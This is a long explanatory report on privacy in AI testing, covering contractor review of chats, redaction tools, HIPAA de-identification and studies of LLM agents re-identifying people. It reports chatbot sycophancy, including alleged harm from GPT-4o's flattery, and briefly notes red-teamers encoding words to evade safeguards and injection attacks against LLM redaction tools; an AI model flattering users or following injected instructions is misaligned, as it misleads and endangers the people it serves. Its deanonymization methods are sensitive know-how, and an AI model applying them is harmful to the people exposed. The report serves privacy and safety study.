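According to TechCrunch, relying on contractors creates serious confidentiality risks because they decide what counts as confidential. For example, a former paralegal who uploads a memo about a divorce can easily delete the couple's names. But the memo may still describe a family bakery, a child's illness and a disputed house, and anyone who knows the couple would recognise them. Tracked changes may also preserve the deleted names. Spreadsheets can have hidden columns, and a code repository normally stores its contributors' names and email addresses.

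The paralegal also has some reason to delete too little, since a memo without its details is less useful as an example of real work. Neither the law firm nor the couple is there to object. A ChatGPT user can at least turn off a setting, but the couple has no account with anyone involved and will probably never hear about the upload.

It would be safer for the law firm to approve each file before it leaves, because the firm knows the client and owes the duty of confidence. Many firms would refuse. OpenAI could then pay the paralegal to write a new memo about an invented divorce, which would cost more but still draw on the paralegal's knowledge of the work.

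### Outside assessors

Independent safety assessors might also read users' chats. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access like that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), from OpenAI, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each working within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information from what they publish.

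An assessor with "employee-like access" may still not be allowed to open a user's conversation, since an AI company's own employees do not necessarily have that right. OpenAI's employees need one of the four reasons listed on the help page, and independent assessment is not among them. An assessor investigating misuse of ChatGPT might qualify under the first reason, but one testing a new model before release would have no obvious need for anyone's chats.

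An assessor who never sees live use has to trust the company's account of how often its model gives users dangerous advice. But giving assessors access lets more strangers read private conversations, and redacting the final report cannot undo that. Agreements with assessors should therefore state separately whether assessors may see user conversations, in what form, and for which questions, rather than grant general access.

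### What human readers can catch

The companies' best argument for human review is that it can catch flattery. Companies can't rely on users to report it, because a person who enjoys hearing that a bad business plan is brilliant may click thumbs up. An automated grader may have the same weakness as the chatbot, especially if developers trained both in similar ways. An outsider who reads both the plan and the praise is more likely to notice that the praise is undeserved.

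Cox calls excessive sycophancy a key problem for OpenAI and cites lawsuits alleging that the flattery of an earlier model, GPT-4o, contributed to several suicides. The internal documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human. Both faults seem likely to matter most in long, personal conversations, which are hard to invent convincingly and are also the ones users would least want a stranger to read.

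The argument is weaker for unsafe answers, at least as a defence of Project Lily, whose contractors check only for obvious factual errors. If ChatGPT recommended the wrong sleeping pill to the teacher in a warm, natural tone without emojis, a contractor with no medical training might give the answer a high score. Catching that mistake requires a clinician or a separate safety review, and a clinician could test for it with an invented patient.

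Critics mostly object that users do not expect people to read their conversations. One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not "imagine some contractor somewhere" analysing their chats. This is only one worker's impression, but the chats offer some support for it. Tech Times UK reports that users often ask ChatGPT to keep a secret, which they would be unlikely to do if they pictured a contractor reading the request.

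A plain notice next to the box where people type could answer much of this objection. Some users would then write less or opt out, and OpenAI would lose some of its most informative conversations. That would weaken its testing, but it is hard to defend keeping those conversations only because users don't know who reads them. A notice would not help the friends, patients and relatives whom users write about.

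### Ways to read fewer conversations

Companies can learn much about their users without having people read whole conversations. Anthropic described one system for doing this, Clio, in 2024. A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a description of each group, such as "questions about whether a medicine is safe with an existing illness". The system discards groups that are too small, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information before an analyst reads them.

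The teacher's chat would probably be one of many in a large group about sleep or medicines, but this protection depends on every step working. If the first summary keeps the word "porphyria" and the grouping is fine enough, her chat could end up in a group with very few real people in it. A minimum group size helps less if one person can write many of the conversations, because an outsider who knew something about her could submit dozens of similar chats to push her group above the minimum. The outsider would also need to see the resulting descriptions, so the attack is more plausible when a company publishes them than when only its staff can read them.

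Grouped summaries also cannot replace everything contractors do. They can show that thousands of people ask about sleeping pills, but not whether a particular answer was condescending. A model could scan each chat for condescension and report only the totals, but the company would then depend on the automated judgement that human readers were supposed to check.

The two approaches work better together. A company could use grouped summaries to find out what people ask and where answers seem to go wrong, then have specialists write invented conversations about those topics for contractors to grade. For faults that appear only in long, real exchanges, it could ask users to let a person read one particular conversation, and show them the text that person would see. Volunteers would differ from other users, probably by being less private, so their chats would not be a fair sample. The chats would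 still be good enough for judging emojis, and contractors could do most of that work without seeing a memory summary.

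## How much identifying information survives automated redaction?

Before a Project Lily contractor reads a chat, OpenAI uses software to try to remove the personal details. Hospitals use similar tools on patients' notes before they share them. In recent tests on medical text, the better tools found roughly 95% to 99% of the identifiers. A long hospital note can contain more than fifty identifiers, so even a good tool often misses one or two.

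Researchers score redaction tools on recall and precision. Recall is the share of real identifiers that the tool finds, so a missed surname lowers it. Precision is the share of the tool's removals that were identifiers, so deleting a drug name lowers it.

### How redaction tools work

The oldest tools use pattern rules, such as one that treats any ten-digit number as a phone number. Many also use lists of surnames, towns and hospitals. Rules work well for identifiers with a fixed format, but they can't distinguish the month of May from a patient named May.

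A trained name-finder is a small language model that has learned from notes in which people marked every identifier. It uses the surrounding words, so it can recognise "Berg" as a name in "Mrs Berg slept badly" even if no list of names includes it.

Large language models don't need marked notes. The user describes what to remove, and the model returns the text with placeholders such as "[NAME]". Because the model rewrites the whole text, it can change the facts. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025) found that one small model, Gemma-7b, invented past injuries and treatment advice. The larger GPT models in the same test showed no sign of this. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) describes a safer design, in which the model only lists the identifiers and ordinary software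 finds and replaces them.

Some tools insert realistic substitutes instead of placeholders, so that "Anna Berg" becomes "Maria Holm". If the tool misses a real name elsewhere, a stranger cannot easily tell it from the invented ones. Researchers call this "hiding in plain sight". It would not work against a colleague who already knows Anna Berg, and it works poorly if "Maria Holm" appears five times in a note and "Anna Berg" once. Substitutes also help red-teamers by keeping the prompt natural, whereas a row of placeholders might reveal that it is a test.

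### HIPAA's two routes

HIPAA gives US hospitals two ways to de-identify health information, set out in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, part of the online edition of federal regulations. The first, Safe Harbor, requires the hospital to remove 18 types of identifier:

- names
- places smaller than a state, although the first three digits of a zip code can stay if the area has more than 20,000 people
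- dates more exact than a year, and ages over 89
- telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers
- vehicle and device identifiers
- web addresses and IP addresses
- fingerprints, voiceprints and similar biometric data
- full-face photographs
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

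The list covers identifiers of the patient's relatives, employers and household members as well as the patient's own. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient. If Anna Berg were an American patient, Safe Harbor would require the hospital to remove her name, record number, town, and the day and month of each admission. The hospital could keep her age, job and porphyria diagnosis unless it knew that they could identify her.

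Under Expert Determination, someone with suitable statistical experience must judge that the risk that an expected recipient could identify anyone is "very small", and document the analysis. The regulation does not put a number on "very small". This route is more flexible: an expert might allow exact admission dates in a closed laboratory but object to the word "porphyria" in a case going to several AI companies.

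HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) acknowledges that both of HIPAA's de-identification methods, Expert Determination and Safe Harbor, leave some risk of identification. Once information satisfies either method, the Privacy Rule no longer restricts its use. Safe Harbor requires removing all the listed identifiers and does not mention recall, so a tool's high average recall does not excuse a record number it missed in a particular note.

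### The Texas Children's Hospital study

The most detailed recent test is *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, August 2026). The study ran eight large language models and several older tools on 100 cancer notes from Texas Children's Hospital in Houston. Three trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers in the notes, almost three-quarters of them dates.

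Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best balance of recall (96.0%) and precision (88.3%). DeepSeek V3.2 found more of the identifiers (98.3%) but made 2,264 wrong removals, compared with Sonnet's 679. Pattern rules alone found 57.4% of the identifiers.

TiDE, a tool from Stanford, found 75.9% of identifiers in the cancer notes. It normally also searches for a list of each patient's known identifiers, which the researchers withheld because the other tools had no such list. They did not run TiDE with its list on the cancer notes, but the missing list may not explain much of the gap. On 49 neurology notes from the same hospital, TiDE found 97.6% of identifiers without the list and 97.1% with it. The neurology notes mostly contained standard identifiers, while the cancer notes had more pager numbers and local codes, which TiDE often missed.

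Sonnet missed 211 identifiers, and 61 of them were local, such as "TCH" for the hospital or the name of one of its buildings. The basic prompt described HIPAA's 18 types but did not indicate that "TCH" was a hospital. When the researchers named four kinds of local identifier in the prompt, with examples, Sonnet found 48 of the 61, but its precision fell from 88.1% to 80.7%, averaged over five runs. Further instructions to keep details such as drug doses and laboratory values raised precision to 82.9%. The researchers wrote these additions after studying Sonnet's errors on the same notes, so the gain on new notes may be smaller.

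The models also removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked, which were initially counted as errors. An expert reviewed 49 of them, from the ten notes where models and annotators disagreed most, and judged all 49 to be real identifiers. The team then marked the same terms wherever they occurred in those ten notes, which added 227 identifiers. Sonnet's recall on the ten notes with the basic prompt fell from 97.2% to 84.7%, although its output was no worse. The earlier score was too high because the annotators and the model had missed many of the same identifiers.

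The expert did not review a random sample, so the 414 items may not all be real, and recall may not fall this far on every note. Some misses are also more serious than others. A patient's surname reveals far more than "TCH", which reveals little when the published study names the hospital. Palacios and colleagues respond that a named clinic, a rare diagnosis and a date can together identify someone. That is plausible for a porphyria patient in a small town, so testers should count misses by type as well as in total.

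### How many notes come out clean?

The Texas notes had about 53 identifiers each. A tool with 96% recall misses 4% of them, or about two per note. If the tool had an independent 4% chance of missing each identifier, the chance that it would find all 53 would be:

0.96^53 ≈ 0.11

Only about 11 notes in 100 would then be clean.

The true share of clean notes is higher because misses cluster in certain notes. Long notes contain more identifiers, so they are more likely to have at least one miss. Suppose half the notes had 6 identifiers and half had 100, which gives the same average of 53. About 78% of the short notes would be clean but only 2% of the long ones, or 40% overall. A tool that misses "TCH" once will also probably miss it throughout the note, so ten such misses would leave one note with identifiers instead of ten.

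In the study's supplement, DeepSeek had 98.3% recall and left about 60% of the notes clean, with no missed identifiers. If its misses had been independent, only about 40% would have been clean. No model exceeded 65%. These figures rely on the original annotations, so the real shares are probably lower. Clustering also means more misses in each of the remaining notes. DeepSeek missed about 90 identifiers, an average of more than two per note that was not clean.

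### Results on shorter records

Two other hospital studies reported similar recall but left far fewer identifiers in each record. Kuo and colleagues tested nine tools on 3,650 scan and tissue reports from a hospital group in Oxford. Dorémus, Russon and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification*, used 3,000 short notes that nurses had typed as patients arrived at an emergency department in Bordeaux. The difference comes mainly from how many identifiers each record contained:

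| Study | Identifiers per record | Recall of the best tool | Identifiers left per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palacios and colleagues, long cancer notes | 53 | 96% | 2.1 |
| Kuo and colleagues, scan and tissue reports | 4.8 (counted in words) | 95% | 0.24 |
| Dorémus and colleagues, emergency notes | 0.64 | 96% | 0.02 |

Microsoft's Azure service was the best tool in the Oxford study, but a single clinician did better, finding 98.6% of the identifying words. When two clinicians disagreed, it was always because one had overlooked a word, so a second reader should help. Azure found 97.6% of names, but only 31 of the 6,901 names belonged to patients or their relatives, so the study is weak evidence of how well Azure finds those names, which matter most. The tests date from 2024, and newer models may do better.

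Only four of the 3,000 notes in the Bordeaux study kept a person's name, and only one of those names was a patient's. However, just 935 of the notes contained any identifier to begin with, and 63 of those, about one in fifteen, kept at least one, usually the name of a town or a hospital. The researchers had also trained their model on some 6,000 notes from the same department, so its training data already included the local style.

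### Tools that run inside the hospital

A hospital that sends its notes to an outside model for redaction has already shared the originals. Palacios and colleagues did this under a contract that barred the provider from keeping the text. Burkin's toolkit, which appeared in November 2026, avoids the problem by running entirely on one workstation. It combines pattern rules, a model trained to find names, and Google's Gemma 4 model, and removes whatever any of them finds. If one part fails, the toolkit returns nothing, so that nobody mistakes a partly redacted note for a finished one.

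On a set of nursing notes, the redaction system missed 10 of 889 identifiers, a recall of 98.9%. Its precision was only 54%, but identifiers were so rare in the notes that the wrong removals amounted to just 0.57% of the other text. Without the name-finder, recall was 96.5% and precision 83%. All the hospital notes came from one Boston hospital, and their original identifiers had been replaced with invented ones, which may be easier to find than real ones.

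Burkin also had the language model check its own findings, and it wrongly rejected about a quarter of the true identifiers. Palacios and colleagues tried 14 arrangements with several passes or several models, and none beat a single pass with a good prompt on the combined score. A second check is more likely to help if a person or a different kind of tool does it.

Burkin's tests included OpenAI Privacy Filter, which has the same name as the software in Project Lily. At its default settings, the filter found 33% of the identifiers in the nursing notes and 70% in a set of short medical queries. OpenAI may use a different version or other settings for its own chats, and nobody had adapted the filter to medical text. Still, these results are a good reason for OpenAI to publish its filter's recall on real conversations.

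### New hospitals and unfamiliar names

A tool's score at one hospital may not hold at another. Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, trained models on referral letters from Alberta, Canada, and tested them on American discharge summaries. Recall fell from 90% to 64% for the language model Qwen-7B but held at 98% for BERT, a much smaller model, so larger models are not always the safer choice.

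BERT found 99% of identifiers, such as names and addresses, when they followed American conventions, but only 75% to 83% when Zambare and colleagues substituted Mandarin, Spanish, Hindi, French or Bengali ones. Such a tool would give patients from these backgrounds less protection. After training on more varied identifiers, BERT found at least 98%, even for a language not included in that training.

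Training a redaction tool on local records can also make it worse at finding some identifiers. Kuo and colleagues adapted AnonCAT with 365 Oxford records, and its recall for phone numbers rose from 24% to 99% as it learned the hospital's internal extensions. But its recall for names fell from 98% to 79%, which a team checking only phone numbers would have missed.

### When redaction removes clinical facts

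In *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) examined what redaction tools delete by mistake. For each tool and dataset, a physician and a computer scientist reviewed 500 wrong removals and decided whether each had changed a clinically relevant fact. The number that had ranged from 14 for a combination of two tools on Canadian referral letters to 444 for Deidentify on American discharge summaries. Llama 3.3 had 89 on the letters and 252 on the summaries. Physicians rated the clinical impact of most of these changes as high.

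Such a deletion could produce a false result in a red-team test. If the tool removes one of a patient's medicines and the chatbot then recommends a drug that interacts with it, the testers would record a dangerous answer even though the chatbot had no way to know about the medicine. The chatbot can also pass a test it would otherwise have failed, if the tool deletes the misleading detail that made the case hard. Someone who understands the case should therefore compare the redacted version with the original before the test, and again if the chatbot fails.

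Automated checks are not yet good enough to replace that person. One existing method compares the diagnosis codes a model assigns before and after redaction. Aghakasiri and colleagues point out that this method usually misses changes to details about a patient's job or family situation, which can affect treatment without changing the diagnosis.

### Redacting red-team prompts

None of these studies used red-team prompts, which are often short, informal and typed live. A doctor might write, "AB, 34F teacher, AIP, in HGH since 3/11, not sleeping, what can I give her?", where "AIP" is acute intermittent porphyria and "HGH" is Harwick General Hospital. A pattern rule would probably catch the date. A name-finder could easily miss the initials, and a language model might read "HGH" as human growth hormone and leave it in. A more aggressive tool might delete "AIP" as another local abbreviation,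 and the prompt would then no longer test whether the model being evaluated accounts for the patient's porphyria.

The closest evidence is Burkin's test on 1,051 short medical queries, in which the toolkit missed only 8 of 2,976 identifiers, with 97% precision. But GPT-4o wrote those queries, and a doctor in a hurry is likely to write less tidily. The Bordeaux notes are probably a better guide to hurried typing. Of the 44 notes that still contained a place or institution after redaction, 15 involved an abbreviation or acronym and two involved a typing error.

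Red-teamers sometimes misspell or encode words to get past a chatbot's safeguards, which could also hide a name from the redaction tool. If the tool is a language model, an attack that tells a model to ignore its instructions might also disrupt the redaction.

Organisers can prevent some of these problems by adding the hospital's abbreviations, buildings, wards and staff to the tool's instructions before the exercise, much as the Texas team did. They can also ask participants to write the names of illnesses in full, which makes the tool less likely to mistake a diagnosis for a hospital.

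The tool must then run before the prompt leaves the tester's computer or the hospital's network, because cleaning the log afterwards does not remove the provider's copy. This need not add much delay, since Burkin's language model took about 0.4 seconds per nursing note on a single graphics card. The tester should check and approve the cleaned prompt before sending it, which also gives them a chance to notice a missing medicine.

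Organisers should also test the tool on their own prompts. If two people check 100 cleaned prompts and find no identifiers, the true share of prompts with a leftover identifier could still be as high as about 3%, or about 60 prompts in an exercise with 2,000 prompts built from real cases.

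## Can people be identified after their names are removed?

Even if a redaction tool works perfectly and removes Anna Berg's name, town, record number and admission dates from the doctor's prompt, the prompt still describes a 34-year-old teacher with porphyria who can't sleep. Someone trying to identify her can look for the same story in a source that names her, such as a fundraising page or a newspaper article about a teacher's rare illness. A colleague who already knows the story may recognize her without searching.

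Re-identification therefore needs a text detailed enough to fit very few people, and outside information that connects some of those details to a name. The outside information can be ordinary. In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that sex, birth date and zip code together single out about 87% of Americans. She also found a Massachusetts governor's records in medical data that contained no names. This work influenced HIPAA's Safe Harbor rule, according to *Paradox of De-identification* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

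### Matching records to houses

In *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data*, Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues later tested whether Safe Harbor is strict enough, using a study in which researchers had measured pollutants in the air and dust of 50 Californian homes. Two members of the team tried to name the residents. Four others held the true names and checked the guesses without knowing how the first two had made them.

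The study data described participants' homes, so the attackers could compare it with a property tax register that cost them $35. In one neighbourhood, they correctly named 8 of 32 participants when the data gave exact birth years, which Safe Harbor allows, but only one when it gave birth years in ranges of 10 or 20 years.

Earlier studies had put the risk for Safe Harbor data at 0.013% and 0.04%, but they had considered only demographic details such as age and sex. The facts about the houses raised the risk, and Safe Harbor doesn't list the number of bedrooms as an identifier. The test was small, though, and the attackers already knew which neighbourhoods the study had covered, so they had far fewer people to consider than if the homes could have been anywhere in the country.

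### The interviews that Anthropic published

Language models have made this kind of matching much easier, because they can read an ordinary story and search the web for it. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals about their use of AI. The company had removed some identifying details. The interviewer asked the 125 scientists among them to describe a recent research project from the first idea to the final result, so some of their answers may describe published papers.

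Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found that 24 of the 125 scientists' transcripts mentioned a publication. A model with web search reported very high confidence in matching seven of the 24 to specific works. Li checked the seven matches by hand and rejected one because the interviewee's project was probably still under review, which left six. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

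A link to a paper does not always identify the interviewee, because any co-author could have given the interview. But some of the six works were dissertations, which have only one author. The six linked transcripts are a quarter of those that mentioned a publication, but only about 5% of all the scientists' transcripts. Li points out that this share could grow without any change to the transcripts, because some of the scientists were describing work that had not yet been published.

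Exposure could hurt the people interviewed, even though the transcripts contain no medical secrets, because some of the scientists doubted their own technical skills or criticised their collaborators. Li told Anthropic about the matches a day after the release and suggested taking the dataset down. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to publication of the transcripts, though this doesn't show what they understood they were agreeing to. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

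In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried a different method on 33 of the scientists who had talked about past research. Their system named 11 people and gave no name for the other 22. They judged by hand that nine of the 11 names were right, a precision of 82%, but could not confirm this because only Anthropic and the interviewees know who took part.

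In *AgentDoxx* (October 2026), Wen and Li extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches (3.4%) that survived several rounds of checking. The share is probably lower than among the scientists because most workers do not publish what they do. A nurse or an accountant may describe a project in just as much detail, but there is often no public document to match it to.

### Tests with known answers

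To measure accuracy properly, researchers need to know the true identity of each person in the test. Lermen and colleagues therefore collected 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers from a summary of each person's posts and asked an AI agent to identify the person. The agent named the right person in 226 cases and the wrong person in 25, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

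The researchers warn that these users were much easier to identify than most people who post under a pseudonym. Someone who links to a LinkedIn profile is not trying to hide and has probably mentioned an employer or a project elsewhere. In a smaller test on 36 Reddit users who had discussed their careers, the agent identified only nine, apparently because many of the others had written about software in general terms.

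More text makes a person much easier to identify. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' comments about films into two profiles and tried to match them. With the system set so that 90% of its matches were correct, it matched 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both profiles and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A single red-team prompt is more like the one-film case, while a long chat, or twenty prompts about the same patient, is more like the ten-film case.

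Wen and Li also built a test with known answers. They used GPT-5.4-mini to write 822 fictional interviews based on public facts about real people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit. The five strongest combinations of model and settings named 47% to 48% of these people. Even without web search, three models named 15% to 28% from what they had learned in training. Blocking web search does not fully protect a well-known person, though it would probably protect someone whom no website mentions. The people in this test had sought public attention, and Wen and Li caution that their results do not estimate the risk for the general population.

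They then tested defences on 143 interviews, all of which had a subject that at least one model had already identified. Software that masked the remaining names reduced average accuracy from 75% to 62%, but at least one of 12 model set-ups still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews. That rate can't be applied to redacted texts in general, because the sample excluded everyone whom no model had found before the masking. The test does show that masking more names achieves little when a job, a project and a period of years are already enough to identify someone.

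False details worked better. When Wen and Li replaced facts about each person with plausible inventions, average accuracy fell to 34%, and no model identified the person in 44 of the 143 interviews. But when a detail contradicted their best candidate, some models treated it as a transcription error and kept the candidate. Testers who disguise a real case by turning the teacher into a shop assistant may therefore not protect her if the rest of the story still fits.

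Instructions to respect privacy reduced accuracy further, to 22%. However, in 37% of the attempts where the model withheld a name, its web searches had already found the correct one. The log of a red-team exercise on a model with web search could therefore contain the name of a patient whom the tester had anonymized.

### Clinical details that carry identity

Patients seldom publish their diagnoses, so an attacker who wants to match a clinical note to a person usually needs a list of patients. In *DIRI*, Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024) trained a model to match redacted notes about heart-failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York to the hospital's demographic records. Even with the most thorough redaction, which masked over 20% of the text, the model matched about 9% of the notes to the right person in a database of several thousand. In one case, the patient was the only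 one in the database with their combination of age, sex and city.

The test favoured the attacker. The researchers selected notes with a lot of identifying content, and the method requires the hospital's own demographic records and tens of thousands of other notes for training. An outsider is unlikely to have these, but a hospital employee might.

Jiang and colleagues at New York University argue that better redaction cannot solve the problem. A person's age, home and way of life affect which illnesses they get and what they tell their doctor. Redaction removes the birth date and address, but anyone who knows how illnesses and habits vary between groups can infer details about the patient from what remains. In their example, a patient's pregnancy and love of dressage remain in a redacted note. These details suggest a woman who lives in a wealthy area. Deleting the mention of pregnancy would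 hide more about her but make the note useless for studying pregnancy.

To test whether redacted medical notes still reveal personal facts, researchers used 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients to train a language model to guess six facts, including the patient's sex, insurance type and part of New York. For the part of the city, the model scored 0.59 with only the diagnosis, 0.78 with the redacted note and 0.83 with the original, compared with 0.5 for chance.

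The diagnosis alone was therefore only a little better than chance, which is weak support for the claim that medical facts identify people. The rest of the redacted note was much more revealing, but some of that may come from identifiers the software missed, such as the name of a clinic in Brooklyn, which shows where the patient probably lives.

Jiang and colleagues then used the guesses to search a list of about 17,000 patients and picked one of the matching people at random. The best version had a 0.34% chance of finding the right patient, or about one in 300, compared with 0.0091% when they guessed the most common answer for each fact. An attacker who looked up the matching people online could do better than a random pick. But the researchers assumed that the attacker had a complete list of the patients, which an outsider would seldom have.

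The researchers also applied the 0.34% risk to the urban population of the United States and concluded that accepting it would expose more than 800,000 people. That calculation is hard to defend, because a guess that narrows a list of 17,000 people to 300 candidates would leave far more candidates on a list of 278 million.

### Why a confident match can be wrong

A description is less likely to identify someone when the list of possible people is longer, because more of them will fit it. Suppose the details about a patient in a prompt fit one person in 1,000. If an attacker knows that the patient is among 200 people treated at a certain clinic, the expected number of others who fit is 0.2, so a single match is probably right. If the attacker knows only that the patient lives in a town of 20,000, about 20 others fit, and a guess has roughly a one in 21 chance of being right. In a country of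 60 million, about 60,000 people fit.

Matching success falls less as the number of candidates grows if the profiles are very detailed. When Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts at 90% precision, they found 68% of the right accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. These users had often written enough to be distinguished from many others, but a three-line prompt may not contain enough detail to single out a patient.

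An attacker also has to consider that the right person may not be on the list at all. In the Hacker News test, everyone had a LinkedIn profile to find. Most patients in a red-team dataset would have no public page that mentions their illness. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect, which in simpler notation is:

precision = pc / (pc + pw + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of cases whose subject is on the attacker's list. Among those cases, c is the share in which the attacker names the right person, and w is the share in which the attacker names the wrong person. Among the remaining cases, f is the share in which the attacker names anyone.

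Suppose a team publishes 10,000 real cases, and an attacker has a method with c = 50%, w = 2% and f = 2%. These are invented numbers, but they describe a rather good attack:

| Cases whose subject is on the list | Right names | Wrong names | Chance that a name is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2,500 | 200 | 93% |
| 100 | 50 | 200 | 20% |
| 10 | 5 | 200 | 2% |

The method is equally good in every row, but in the last row the attacker has 205 names and no easy way to tell which five are right.

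The attacker can respond by naming people only when the evidence is very strong. Lermen and colleagues estimate that on long Reddit histories, their attack could still find about 9% of the matchable users at 90% precision even if only one user in 10,000 had a match. This estimate is shaky because it requires the attack to name somebody for only about one in a million users without a match, and the researchers tested it on only 5,000 such users. Even if it made no mistakes on them, the true error rate could be as high as about 3 in 5,000, and then nearly all the names would be wrong. An attacker could still plausibly identify a few very distinctive people, and red-team cases tend to be distinctive.

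Low precision gives the patients in the dataset some protection, but wrong matches harm other people. Sweeney and colleagues observe that a person strongly associated with a record will probably suffer the same harm whether or not the match is right. If parents wrongly decide that the teacher in the prompt is one of Anna Berg's colleagues, that colleague may have to deny an illness she has never had. Models do not reliably withhold a name in such cases. Wen and Li looked at attempts where the right name had appeared in the search results but the model settled on someone else, and in 82% of them it named a specific wrong person.

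### Has this happened to patients?

The attack studies show that people can be re-identified, usually under conditions that favour the attacker, but reports of actual harm are much harder to find. A team at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston searched the scientific literature and more than 10,000 US media outlets for cases in which someone had re-identified a patient from public health data. It found none between September 2016 and September 2021 (*Risks of Sharing De-Identified Health Care Data for Research Purposes Are Low*, 2022). Over the same period, data breaches exposed the health records of nearly 100 million people.

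This is real evidence that re-identification was uncommon, because researchers around the world had access to large sets of de-identified records in those years, and somebody would probably have reported a case if it happened often. The comparison with breaches also makes sense, because a criminal who wants medical secrets gains more from stealing files that still have names on them. The senior researcher, Leo Anthony Celi, adds that withholding data also harms patients, who lose the treatments that research might have produced.

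Still, the search could find only cases that someone had reported. A person who recognises a neighbour in a dataset has no reason to make it public, and the neighbour may never find out. The search also ended more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, when matching a story to the web took skill and patience, and Li has since done it for less than $0.50. Celi helped create the MIMIC databases, so he knows the subject well but has an interest in the answer.

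Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about doctors' notes and letters in a British review, *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*. They judge the risk very low when hospitals de-identify the text and keep it in a secure environment. They cite an earlier review that found only six published attacks on health data, none on clinical text. Only one of the six involved data de-identified to a recognised standard, and its success rate was 0.013%. This appears to be the figure that Sweeney and colleagues criticised for considering only demographic details.

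Ford and colleagues estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities that the software misses an identifier, that an attacker recognises it among the invented substitutes, and that the attacker gets access to the text. Each is small, so the product is close to zero. But the calculation covers only missed identifiers. Elsewhere in the review, the researchers acknowledge that a unique event can also reveal someone, such as leaving prison on a particular date or living on the 14th floor of a council block with a broken lift. Removing every name would leave these details in the text.

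Their main defence against this is a secure environment, where approved researchers read the text on the hospital's system and cannot bring in another dataset to compare it with. This seems a good defence for hospital research, but it does not apply to a red-team prompt that a doctor sends to an outside AI company, because the text has left the hospital's system. Running the model inside the secure environment, much as the Mayo Clinic team did in its sandbox, would keep most of the protection, but only for models that the hospital can install.

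Both sides could therefore be right about the data they studied. Thousands of approved researchers may have used hospital notes without identifying anyone, but anybody with a web-searching model could try to identify the people in a published set of unusual cases. Nobody has run these attacks on a real red-team dataset, so the size of that risk is unknown.

### What the law calls identifiable

The legal threshold for de-identification need not match what an attacker can do. A note can meet Safe Harbor even if a researcher could identify the patient using a property register, as long as the hospital does not know that. The Californian pollution study shows this mismatch, although HIPAA did not cover the study.

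Ford and colleagues explain that, under UK and EU law, data is personal if anyone could identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used. De-identified records usually remain personal data under this test, and only anonymous data falls outside the law. Whether a file counts as personal data can also depend on who holds it, since a recipient without the hospital's list matching codes to names may be unable to identify anyone.

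The result of a test based on likely means can change as technology changes. A search that takes an investigator a week may not be reasonably likely for an ordinary patient's record, but one that takes four minutes and costs $0.50 is harder to rule out. A case that was anonymous when a team published it in 2022 might therefore be personal data now, even though nobody has changed it or tried to identify the patient.

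### People who already know part of the story

Anna Berg's head teacher could identify her more easily than a stranger could, because the head has a staff of perhaps 25 to consider rather than a large population. If a published case describes a 34-year-old teacher who spent part of March in hospital, the head may need only to remember who was away. She can recognise Anna without already knowing about her porphyria, and then learn about it from the case.

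Which details need hiding therefore depends on the reader. Removing the town makes a stranger's search much harder but hardly affects the head teacher, who already suspects that the case is local. Removing the month of the admission hinders her more, because she could otherwise compare it with staff absences. Changing the job may help most, since she would then have little reason to think of her own staff.

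Changing the details of a case is less likely to mislead relatives. Anna Berg's sister probably knows about the porphyria, the sleeplessness and the worry about work, so she could recognise Anna even if the case described a 41-year-old shop assistant. She might learn little about the illness but a good deal about what Anna told the nurse in confidence. Porphyria is inherited, so a reader who identifies Anna also learns that her sister may carry it.

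Hospital staff have similar advantages. A nurse on the ward may recognise a patient from one odd remark, and an employee with access to the demographic records has the kind of list that Morris and colleagues used. These staff often have a right to see the patient's file, but not necessarily to know that a particular prompt or chat is about that patient.

AI companies can also hold background information that helps identify people. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a provider could use people's earlier chats under their own accounts to recognise them when they sent prompts through a service that hides their account. When the matching was set to wrongly link no more than 10% of people who had no earlier chats on file, it correctly linked at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of programmers using coding assistants,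 and for up to about 10% of general chatbot users.

The programmers' figure comes from only about 30 people, many of whom presumably kept returning to the same project. The figure for general users is a better guide to red-teaming, since half of their conversations contained 45 words or fewer. The share of links that are correct also depends on how many of the anonymous users have earlier chats on file. If 1,000 did and 1,000 did not, the provider might link 100 people correctly and 100 wrongly. Software that rewrote the prompts in a uniform style or replaced identifying details made little difference.

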